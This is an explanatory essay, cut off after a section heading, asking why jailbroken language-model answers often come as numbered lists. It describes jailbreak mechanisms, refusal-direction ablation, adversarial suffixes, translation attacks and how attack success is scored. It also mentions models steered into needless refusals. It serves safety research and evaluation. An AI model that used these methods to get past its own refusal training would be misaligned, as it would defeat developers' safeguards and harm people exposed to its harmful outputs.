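# Why jailbroken language models answer in numbered steps and lists

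## How chat models refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. The answers are often laid out as numbered steps, bullet points or labelled parts (list form, for short). At least four explanations are possible. Chat models may use list form to help with almost anything, harmful or not. The people who design and score attacks may unintentionally select for lists. Asking for a list may itself weaken refusal. Or the model may have trouble abandoning a reply that it has begun as a list. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how a chat model produces text, how developers teach it to refuse, and how researchers decide that a refusal has failed.

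### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it takes in the request and everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply *y*, consisting of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, to a request *x* is therefore a product:

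$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose a reply has two tokens, the first with probability 0.1 and the second, given the first, with probability 0.9. The whole reply has probability 0.09, so it will seldom appear. But if the first token appears, by chance or because something in the request made it more likely, the second follows nine times in ten. Ordinary generation never deletes a token, although the model can still change course in the tokens that follow. This matters for refusal because there is some evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply.

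### How post-training teaches refusal

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The result, a base model, is good at continuing text and unreliable as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, works from example answers. Developers pair requests with replies they would like to see, then adjust the model to make those replies more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all the examples:

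$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the negative logarithm of the product above. If some of the requests are harmful and the example replies to them are refusals, the model learns to refuse.

The second stage uses preferences between answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines direct preference optimization as training the model on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. For a harmful request, the chosen answer can be a refusal and the rejected one a compliance, meaning a reply that carries out the request, whether or not the result is useful. The older method first trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the chat model's reward. The short history in *RISA* (2026) includes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with example answers and human rankings, and Constitutional AI, a method that replaces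 human labels for harmful outputs with written principles.

Most post-training teaches a model to help, and refusals need only a small share of the data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that about 5% is often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports similar proportions for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, an open model family. Safety prompts made up 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts in supervised fine-tuning (5.1%) and 26,671 of the 259,922 in preference training (10.3%). Not all of these prompts teach refusal. One of the three safety sets is WildGuardMix, and *WildGuard* (2024) describes its training part as containing both benign and harmful prompts, with both compliances and refusals.

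*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave unsafe answers after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that test whether a model refuses, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it again, and after a last stage of reinforcement learning, the finished Instruct model was at 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. In this model, supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced nearly all of the improvement, and the later stages reversed a little of it.

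A refusal can be more than a one-line apology. OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to answer a request fully or to decline it outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) showed that this approach could be brittle. When o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, received two requests for the same technical information, it answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording. For GPT-5, OpenAI used graders that score the reply instead of classifying the request. The reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A plainly dangerous reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, but a refusal can still score well if it explains the reason and offers something useful. GPT-5 declined the engineering-style request this way and gave safe alternatives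 in bullet points, so a list alone doesn't show that a model has complied.

### Jailbreaks and two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made an early attempt to explain jailbreaks in general terms in *Jailbroken*. They defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and sorted the replies by hand into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, without grading accuracy or usefulness. When they sent their 32 main requests unmodified, GPT-4 gave an on-topic response to 3% of them and Claude v1.3 to none, so both models normally refused these requests.

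Wei and colleagues proposed competing objectives as one cause of successful jailbreaks. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims are usually compatible, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocuous-looking instruction or producing an improbable continuation. Wei and colleagues tested the idea by changing only the part of each attack that was supposed to create the conflict. On GPT-4, the success rate fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for another.

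The other cause is mismatched generalization, in which safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining does. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-4 could understand requests written in a certain text encoding, and it gave on-topic responses to 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the requests.

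Both ideas are based on models from early 2023. The authors could not inspect those models' weights or training data, and they acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. The ideas are still useful as hypotheses. A request for a list could exploit either cause, since the layout instruction may compete with refusal, and safety examples may include few harmful requests that ask for a particular layout.

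Neither cause predicts which jailbreaks will work on a given model, and chance plays a surprisingly large part in that. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety post-training and compared how often each failed to refuse each prompt. Between models from a single pretraining run that differed only in the order of their post-training examples, these failure rates correlated at 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for pretraining runs with the same data but different random seeds, little higher than the 0.779 for runs on different data. Among pairs of models with different pretraining seeds, only 27% shared the same most effective attack template out of 91. These models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave more uniformly. Still, if one model fails to refuse more often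 when asked for a list, that is only weak evidence that another will, even one trained on the same data.

### The refusal direction

Refusal also leaves a trace inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long row of numbers, called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the activations between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. They took the average over harmful instructions, which chat models nearly always refused, and subtracted the average over harmless ones, which the models answered:

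$$r = \text{mean activation (refused)} - \text{mean activation (answered)}$$

The refusal direction is the direction of *r*. The calculation used only 128 instructions of each kind, and the paper repeats it for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

When they then added *r* to the models' activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a Google model, normally answered a question about the physical benefits of yoga with a numbered list, but after the addition it declined on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. When they instead removed the part of each activation that lay along this direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused, while their scores on most general tests barely moved. Since changing the activations along this direction changes whether the models refuse, the direction is more than a by-product of refusal.

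Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to measure the effect of an adversarial suffix, a string of text that an attacker appends to a harmful request to defeat refusal. In a small Qwen model, the suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They examined only one suffix on one model, but the same measurement can in principle show whether rewording a request, without changing its subject, moves a model towards refusing or away from it.

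Post-training appears to create most of the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares the direction in post-trained Olmo 3 with its nearest counterpart in the base model and reports a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Refusal probably involves more than a single direction in a model's activations. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing activations along any of them raised refusals of harmful and benign requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused. After the safety direction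 was removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

*HARC* (2026) locates a separate harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request, whereas the refusal direction comes from the tokens just after it. A model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

### Counting successes

Researchers express the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the scoring method counts the reply as a successful jailbreak:

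$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{requests with a successful jailbreak}}{\text{all harmful requests tried}}$$

This fraction has variants. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the average success rate over all attempts from the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If every request gets ten attempts and exactly one of them works, the first figure is 10% and the second is 100%.

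The requests usually come from public collections. AdvBench, from 2023, is a set of harmful instructions that many attack papers use for testing. HarmBench, from 2024, combines a set of harmful behaviours with its own classifier for scoring the replies.

A person or a program then has to decide which replies count as successes. The early method was keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success when it contains no stock refusal phrase. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes a version that checks only the beginning of the reply, while Arditi and colleagues searched the whole reply. Both checks take little computation and give the same result every time on the same reply, but neither tests whether the reply carries out the request.

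An invented case shows the trouble. Imagine that safety training forbade a model to explain how to fold a paper aeroplane, and that a jailbreak drew this reply:

> **Folding a Paper Aeroplane: A Complete Guide**
> 1. Introduction
> 2. What You Will Need
> 3. The Folds
> 4. Troubleshooting
> 5. Conclusion

The reply contains no apology or stock phrase, so keyword matching records a success, even though the reply doesn't describe a single fold. A program that searched the whole reply for apologies could also make the opposite error, counting a full set of folding instructions as a refusal because it ended with "I'm sorry this ran so long." The first kind of error is common in real data. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports that a check of opening phrases, run on replies with human labels, scored every incoherent reply as a successful jailbreak, along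 with about 12% of refusals that addressed the specific request.

Most researchers now use a judge instead, a language model that checks whether a reply is harmful or compliant; *JailMeter* (2026) calls this the mainstream method. A judge asked whether the aeroplane reply explains the folding should answer no, but the verdict depends heavily on the question. JailbreakRadar, one of the scoring methods in Mu's comparison, accepts a relevant reply that only expresses willingness to help, as long as it does more than repeat the prompt, so an empty table of contents might pass. StrongREJECT is stricter. It first rules out refusals, then has the judge rate how specific and how convincing the remaining replies are.

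On 400 replies with human labels, Mu found that StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best of the six methods, JADES, which breaks a request into sub-questions and scores each, reached 92.3%. Davis and colleagues found judges much less reliable. When they asked the judge a plain yes-or-no question, one attack's success rate was 6% with one judge model and 88% with another. Part of that gap may come from the attack itself, since the judge model also gave feedback while each attack ran. Their judges were also small, at 8 to 12 billion parameters against 27 billion for Mu's, and gave plain refusals scores well above zero when they used the StrongREJECT rubric. A reply's style can also affect its score, so two attack success rates are comparable only if the same judge, with the same question, produced both.

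## What has been observed about lists in jailbroken answers

The observation that jailbroken answers come as lists can mean that they are often in list form, that they are in list form more often than refusals are, or that they are in list form more often than the same model's harmless answers to similar requests. Only the comparison with harmless answers could show that the form is peculiar to jailbreaks.

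An invented example shows how one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose someone collects 100 jailbroken answers to harmful requests for instructions, 100 refusals of the same requests, and 100 of the same model's answers to harmless requests for instructions.

| Replies (invented numbers) | In list form | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 jailbroken answers | 70 | 70% |
| 100 refusals | 10 | 10% |
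| 100 harmless how-to answers | 70 | 70% |

This model's jailbroken answers are usually lists, and they are lists seven times as often as its refusals are. Its harmless how-to answers are lists just as often as its jailbroken ones. The jailbreak changes whether the model answers but not how it lays out the answer. Comparing only the first two rows could wrongly suggest that jailbreaks produce lists.

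### The closest thing to a direct count

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) sorted 807 jailbroken replies by structure in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which develops a scoring method that checks whether the steps in a reply are correct and in a workable order. They drew the replies from five public collections, keeping only those that the strictest available label marked as successful jailbreaks. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, read each request and reply and classified the reply as an ordered procedure, a set of independent items in no required order, or a single block, a class that covers code, narrative and refusals.

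| Collection | Basis for counting a success | Replies | Ordered procedures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | one human annotator | 117 | 77 | 65.8% |
| JailbreakBench | three human annotators, all agreeing | 90 | 51 | 56.7% |
| UltraSafety | the collection's own label | 200 | 77 | 38.5% |
| GPTFuzz | an automatic classifier | 200 | 68 | 34.0% |
| WildGuardMix | labels for both compliance and harm | 200 | 49 | 24.5% |
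| All five | | 807 | 322 | 39.9% |

About two in five replies were ordered procedures, but this total depends heavily on how many replies came from each collection. The share was 61.8% (128 of 207) in the two collections where Wu and colleagues relied on human annotators, and 32.3% (194 of 600) in the other three. Stricter labels may favour procedures, or the requests may have been different, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

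The count also doesn't measure list form, because the judge sorted replies by meaning, not layout. A paragraph explaining in order how to fold a paper aeroplane would count as an ordered procedure, while a numbered list of five aeroplane designs would not. Wu and colleagues give no separate shares for unordered items and single blocks, so it is unclear how many of the other 485 replies contain bulleted lists. The share in list form is probably above 39.9%, since chat models often number their steps and any unordered lists would add to the total, but this is a guess.

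The accuracy of the sorting is also unclear. In a small audit, two annotators both accepted the judge's work on 11 of 19 replies (57.9%). In a larger audit that included those replies, a majority of up to three annotators accepted its work on 59 of 63 (93.7%). The looser rule for agreement probably explains part of the gap. Both audits checked the judge's extracted steps as well as its choice of class, and two thirds of the audited replies came from outside the five collections.

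Wu and colleagues classified only the requests that led to the 322 ordered procedures. Of these, 94.7% sought something that works in practice, such as a procedure or code, and they conclude that jailbreak requests mainly seek procedures. But people who received procedures would mostly have asked for them, so the share among all 807 requests could be much lower.

The measured share of jailbroken answers that contain lists also depends on which replies count as jailbroken. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried 50 harmful requests on three models, using attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Out of 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 successes (96.0%) and a judge counted 4 (2.7%). They read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back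 into English. Because a one-sentence translation is not a list, keyword matching would add many replies without lists to the total, while a judge that looks for specific detail would leave most of them out.

### Lists in refusals

Wu and colleagues' rules put every refusal into the single-block class, so their data cannot show how often refusals are lists. No one else seems to have counted this either.

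*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes what refusals contain. It sorted several models' replies to harmful requests, and 77% of the replies did not comply. Of these, 70% gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. A few cited a policy or a lack of ability. Some also offered an alternative or carried one out.

Jailbroken answers are very likely lists more often than the short, formulaic refusals of older models, which contain little to list. The difference may be much smaller for models that explain their refusals and suggest alternatives, because those refusals contain more to list. GPT-5, for example, gave bulleted alternatives to the engineering-style request.

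There is some evidence that a model can follow a format while refusing. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) showed models example answers that all began with the same fixed opening, then measured how often the models copied it when complying and when refusing. OLMo-3.1-32B could copy it in both cases, though models differed. Because the study tested a fixed opening rather than a list, it only suggests that a model can refuse in list form.

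### What the test sets ask for

A jailbroken answer may be a list simply because the request called for one. The mix of requests in public test sets therefore affects the layout of the answers researchers see.

Of the first 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests, 48 are procedural, meaning they ask how to do something. Of these, 31 ask by name for a tutorial, a guide or instructions, and the other 17 use wording such as "teach" or "explain how to". Six others are for a plan or strategy and one is for a list, but none specifies a number of items. The remaining 45 are mostly for a finished product, such as a program, a website, a letter or a fake news story. About half of AdvBench is probably procedural, although a few cases are borderline and the first 100 requests are not a random sample.

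Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, extracted the 40 most frequent words and phrases from AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and found both "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions" among them. They argue that people with real harmful aims rarely write so openly, because such language makes a refusal more likely. If they are right, explicit requests for steps may be more common in the test sets than in real misuse, and lists may be more common in the jailbroken answers too.

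Many of AdvBench's requests are also near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of the requests and found that over 45% were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counted 24 slight variations of one question about building a bomb. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that a language model generated the requests from a small pool of examples its authors had written, which probably explains the duplicates. An average over the whole set therefore counts some how-to questions many times. Nguyen and colleagues avoided much of this repetition by using a 50-request subset that earlier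 researchers had cleared of duplicates.

Other sets have a different mix. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), HarmBench contains 200 standard requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 for copyrighted material, 100 with added context and 110 multimodal ones. A good answer to a copyright request is the text itself, which numbered steps would not improve. Some of the other requests call for code, and the classifier in *HarmBench* (2024) accepts a reply to these only if it contains code. More than half of the JailbreakBench replies in Wu and colleagues' sample were ordered procedures, although the first three of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench's list, *JBB Behaviors*, are for an article, a social media campaign and a speech.

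*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest look at the wording of these requests. Xiao and colleagues use "style pattern" to mean the words in a request that set the form of the answer rather than its subject. In "create a list of healthy snacks", the style pattern is "create a list of". They had GPT-4o reduce each request in seven test sets to its subject, using only words already in the request. GPT-4o removed words from all but 4% of the requests, which left 2,134 with a separable style pattern.

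Nearly every request in the standard sets thus contains some wording about what the answer should be, in addition to a harmful subject, and a model that complies may just be following that wording. The 96% figure doesn't measure how many requests ask for a list. The words that GPT-4o removed range from "How can I" to "Write a script that can", and many of them have nothing to do with lists.

### The missing comparison with harmless answers

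No study appears to have compared the layout of jailbroken answers with that of harmless answers to matched requests. *HarmProfile* (2026) reviews earlier work on the quality of harmful replies, their invented content and how much real capability they provide. It also compares how harmful and how varied the replies are, but it does not cover their layout.

A comparison with just any harmless answers would not do, because a different mix of requests can produce a difference by itself. If *p* is the share of procedural requests in a collection, the share of answers in list form is:

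$$P(\text{list}) = p \, P(\text{list} \mid \text{procedural}) + (1 - p) \, P(\text{list} \mid \text{other})$$

Suppose a model uses lists in 70% of its answers to procedural requests and 20% of its other answers, whether or not the request is harmful. If half of the requests in a jailbreak test set are procedural, 45% of the answers would be lists (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2). If only a fifth of the requests in everyday conversations are procedural, 30% of the answers there would be lists (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). Jailbroken answers would then be lists 1.5 times as often as everyday ones, only because more of the requests are procedural.

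Ordinary chat answers contain plenty of lists. In the conversations analysed in *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025), ChatGPT's replies averaged 6.78 bullet points and 1.92 numbered points. These are averages of items, so a few long lists could account for much of the total, and they can't be compared directly with the share of replies that Wu and colleagues reported.

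Formatting also varies between models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) stripped replies of everything except their formatting and tested whether a classifier could still identify which model had written them. The classifier did little better than chance on base models, probably because they write mostly plain text, but each chat model had its own typical pattern of headings, lists and bold type. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) also found large differences in formatting among twelve models. GPT-5.4 used no headings, bullet points, bold type or numbered lists on the test's topics, even when it wasn't told to avoid them. Comparing an older model's jailbroken answers with GPT-5.4's harmless ones could therefore show a large difference in formatting that jailbreaking didn't cause.

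A proper test would not be very difficult. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) combined 313 harmful requests with 33 types of attack and collected ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 inputs from each of 20 open models. A judge has already scored these replies, about two million in total, and a program could count the list lines in them, as *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) did for answers to health questions. The replies stop at 384 tokens, so some long lists would be cut short, but the program should rarely miss a list entirely.

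The harder part would be writing, for each of the 313 requests, a harmless counterpart that calls for the same kind of answer, and giving it to the same models. Each counterpart would also need the same attack wording as the original. Otherwise, if an attack asked for a particular layout, its effect on the form of the answer would look like an effect of breaking the model's refusal.

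## First view: the list is the model's normal way of helping

The simplest explanation is that list form has nothing to do with jailbreaking. Chat models tend to answer how-to questions in numbered steps, many harmful requests are how-to questions, and a model that fails to refuse one answers it like any other. For a request *x*, the chance of a compliant reply in list form is:

$$P(\text{comply and list} \mid x) = P(\text{comply} \mid x) \times P(\text{list} \mid \text{comply}, x)$$

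On this view, a jailbreak only makes the model more likely to comply. When the model does comply, it is as likely to answer with a list as it would be for a harmless request of the same kind.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, trained on safety examples that differed only in how the refusals were built. Asked the harmless question of how to blow up a balloon, one version declined in prose because the activity could cause harm. Another answered in numbered steps, starting with the choice of a balloon. The question didn't mention a list, so the list came with the helpful answer. This is only one pair of replies, but Arditi and colleagues' yoga example shows the same switch between a numbered answer and a refusal. Their models also scored nearly the same on tests without the refusal direction, which suggests that a model still answers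 in its ordinary way when it no longer refuses.

### How post-training produces lists

Models first see list formatting in pretraining. *The Last Fingerprint* points out that much of the training text from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange is in Markdown, where a dash or a number at the start of a line makes a list item. Developers who filter web text for quality probably keep a disproportionate amount of Markdown, though no one has published a precise estimate of its share of the training data. Base models write mostly plain text, so the habit of answering in lists seems to come mainly from post-training.

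In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared how often models used lists before and after preference training. A version of Llama 3 8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning used lists in 27.0% of its answers. Two models that other developers had made from it by preference training used them in 48.7% and 57.4%.

The increase starts with people or models comparing pairs of answers. A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

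$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If raters choose the list version of an answer two times in three, the reward model should score it higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If η is the weight of the penalty, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a list by:

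$$e^{(r_{\text{list}} - r_{\text{prose}})/\eta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses lists in a quarter of its answers, odds of 1 to 3. With η = 1 the odds double, and the share rises to 40%. With η = 0.5 the odds quadruple and the share is 57%, and with η = 0.25 they rise sixteenfold and the share is 84%. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, and real answers differ in more than layout, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

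To find out whether raters have such a preference, Zhang and colleagues compared the preferred and rejected answers in four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Who chose |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-Preference | 700,000 | a mixture of sources |
| LMSYS-Arena | 49,865 | users of a public chat site |
| AlpacaEval | 169,927 | GPT-4 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,135 | GPT-4, scoring four qualities separately |

Both people and GPT-4 favoured answers with lists, and GPT-4's preference was generally stronger. The effect was weaker in UltraFeedback, perhaps because GPT-4 had to score qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness before the winning answer was chosen.

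Answers with lists may also be better in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled test. They took 200 answers containing lists and removed only the list formatting. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the list version in 44.5% of pairs and the plain version in 2.5%, and called the rest ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the list version 71%, although the paper's summary table has 75.75%. For five open preference models, the figure ranged from 50.5%, almost no preference, to 93.5%. For a sixth, the paper gives both 50% and 82%. The model at 50.5% explicitly scores several qualities of the content, so a reward model need not strongly favor lists.

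A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing a list from a set of comparisons, trained a reward model on the rest, and then repeated the training with a few added pairs in which the list version was always the preferred one.

| Added pairs favouring lists | Reward model's preference for lists |
|---|---|
| none | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
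| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the effect. A chat model can then raise its score from the reward model by adding a list, which is easier than improving the content. With a reward model biased towards lists and bold type, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4% as the number of candidates grew, even without further training. Training had a larger effect when the model repeatedly generated new answers and learned from their scores. One round of this on 20,000 prompts left about as much formatting bias as a single pass over 60,000.

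A preference for lists is only part of the cause, though. The reward model with no added pairs had almost no preference for or against lists, yet training Llama 3 8B Instruct with it still made lists more common. Longer or more thorough answers may score well for other reasons and happen to contain lists.

### Whether lists are still favoured

Reward models may have learned to favour lists because people like them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o answer 100 ordinary questions in both prose and list form. The preference models they tested favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on about 15% of the pairs, a lower rate than for the other four traits studied, which included length and flattery. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, annotators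 had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra examples in which the list version lost. The reward models' disagreement with people over structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the original models had already favoured lists about as much as people did. So a developer who wants to satisfy raters has little reason to remove the preference entirely.

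Zhang and colleagues reduced one reward model's preference for lists from 92.5% to between 53% and 57% by training it to score format separately from quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also reports a method that brings the figure close to 50%. Its uncorrected model starts from the same 92.5%, so this is probably not independent evidence of how strong the preference was. *BiasReducer* (2026) tested reward models for preferences driven by Markdown structure. One of its tests uses pairs in which people chose the shorter answer over a longer one with at least as much formatting, so people do not always prefer more formatting.

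The most recent evidence on chat models is indirect. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 18 current models to 279 open-ended questions, with any request for a particular format removed. Across five open model families, the average difference between models in list use fell by 39.8% from 2024 to 2026. Models have therefore become more alike in when they use lists, but the figure doesn't show whether they use them more or less often. The study may also help explain why people notice lists in jailbroken answers. When annotators rated how similar two answers were in form, list use correlated more strongly with their ratings than any of the other 24 properties measured.

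Some developers now discourage lists. Anthropic uses *system prompts*, the standing instructions its chat model Claude receives before a conversation, to tell Claude to write reports and explanations in prose unless the user asks for a list. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that such instructions often reflect what a model did before it was told not to. If so, Claude would use more lists without them. GPT-5.4 used no lists in the formatting test described earlier, which also suggests that the habit varies between models and can change.

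### Why refusals look different

The contrast between jailbroken answers and refusals also depends on how models learn to refuse. Kim and Kim divide a typical training refusal into a stock statement that the model can't help and an explanation of why. In a sample of 256 examples from the safety data of Bianchi and colleagues, they found that most refusals had both parts in that order. Neither part suits a list, because the statement is one sentence and an explanation of why something is dangerous reads naturally as a paragraph.

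Many refusals from older models had no explanation either. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* sent the same 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified their refusals, with these results for seven of them:

| Model | Refusals giving no reason | Refusals carrying out a safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 66% |
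| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 44% |

When GPT-4o refused without giving a reason, it nearly always used a variant of the same sentence, and 72% of these refusals were identical. Any full answer looks elaborate next to a one-sentence refusal, especially if the answer is numbered.

The newer models in the table usually give a reason for refusing, and many then do something useful. The 16 models together carried out a safer alternative in 39% of their refusals. In one of the study's examples, the model declines to break into an account and then gives steps for securing the user's own. Both the request and the alternative are procedural, so a numbered list would suit the refusal as well as it would have suited compliance. However, the study did not record the layout of responses.

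Developers can also set the layout of refusals directly. In one of its published prompts, Anthropic tells Claude never to use bullet points when it declines a task, because the extra care of writing in prose can make the refusal easier to take. By Willison's reasoning, Claude had probably been using bullet points in its refusals.

Some evidence suggests that safety comparisons reverse the usual preference for lists. Zhang and colleagues counted lists in RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. In 8.36% of its safety pairs, only the rejected answer contained a list, compared with 3.68% where only the preferred answer did. This is probably because the preferred answer is often a refusal, while the rejected one complies with the request. RewardBench is a test set, but if training data has the same pattern, a model could learn to associate lists with helping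 and prose with refusing.

### What the view predicts and where it falls short

If lists are only the model's normal way of helping, its jailbroken answers should contain them as often as its answers to matched harmless requests. The cleanest test would be to remove the refusal direction from a model and give it both the harmful and the harmless requests, because this method, unlike most jailbreaks, doesn't change the wording of the request.

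If this view is right, the kind of request should affect the format of a jailbroken answer as much as it does in ordinary use. A model that complies with a harmful request should write continuous text if asked for a speech or a fake news story, and usually number the steps if asked for a procedure. The mix of requests in the public test sets would then account for much of the list formatting that researchers see.

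The model's ordinary habits should also carry over to its jailbroken answers. A model that seldom uses lists in harmless answers should seldom use them when jailbroken, and an instruction to write in prose should affect both kinds of answer. Within one model family, jailbroken answers should contain more lists after preference training than before it. Zhang and colleagues measured such an increase in harmless answers. If a model that normally writes prose used lists only when jailbroken, even though the prompt didn't ask for them, that would be strong evidence against this view.

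These predictions are untested, but the view is the natural starting point because it relies on a habit that researchers have measured in ordinary answers and does not require a special connection between lists and harm.

The main difficulty with this view is that it explains only the form of an answer once the model has complied, which is P(list | comply, *x*) in the equation at the start. It doesn't explain why asking for a list would raise P(comply | *x*), the probability that the model complies at all. Xiao and colleagues report that style patterns in requests can change whether a model refuses.

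The form of an answer and the decision to refuse may also be less separate than this view assumes. Kim and Kim took safety examples that contained only rationales and added the same friendly opening sentence to each, with no mention of refusing. Llama 3.1 8B answered 71% of a set of harmless but risky-sounding questions after training on the original examples, and 44% after training on the examples with the added sentence. Changing the form of the training answers thus changed which requests the model refused. The experiment involved needless refusals, not jailbreaks, and the added sentence was not a list, so it doesn't show that asking for a list weakens refusal. But it makes it harder to assume that a model first decides whether to help and only then chooses a layout.

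## Second view: scoring and attack design favour lists

Researchers see a jailbroken answer only after someone has designed an attack and a scoring method has counted the reply as a success. If either step favours lists, they will be more common among recorded jailbreaks than among all the harmful answers that models give. For compliant replies, the effect of scoring is:

$$\frac{P(\text{list} \mid \text{recorded})}{P(\text{other} \mid \text{recorded})} = \frac{P(\text{list})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{list})}{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{other})}$$

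Suppose half of a model's compliant replies are lists, and a scoring method accepts 90% of the lists but only 60% of the other replies. The odds of a list then rise from 1 to 1.5, so lists make up 60% of the recorded jailbreaks even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The design of the attack can also raise the odds that a compliant reply is a list, before any scoring.

### What scoring methods reward

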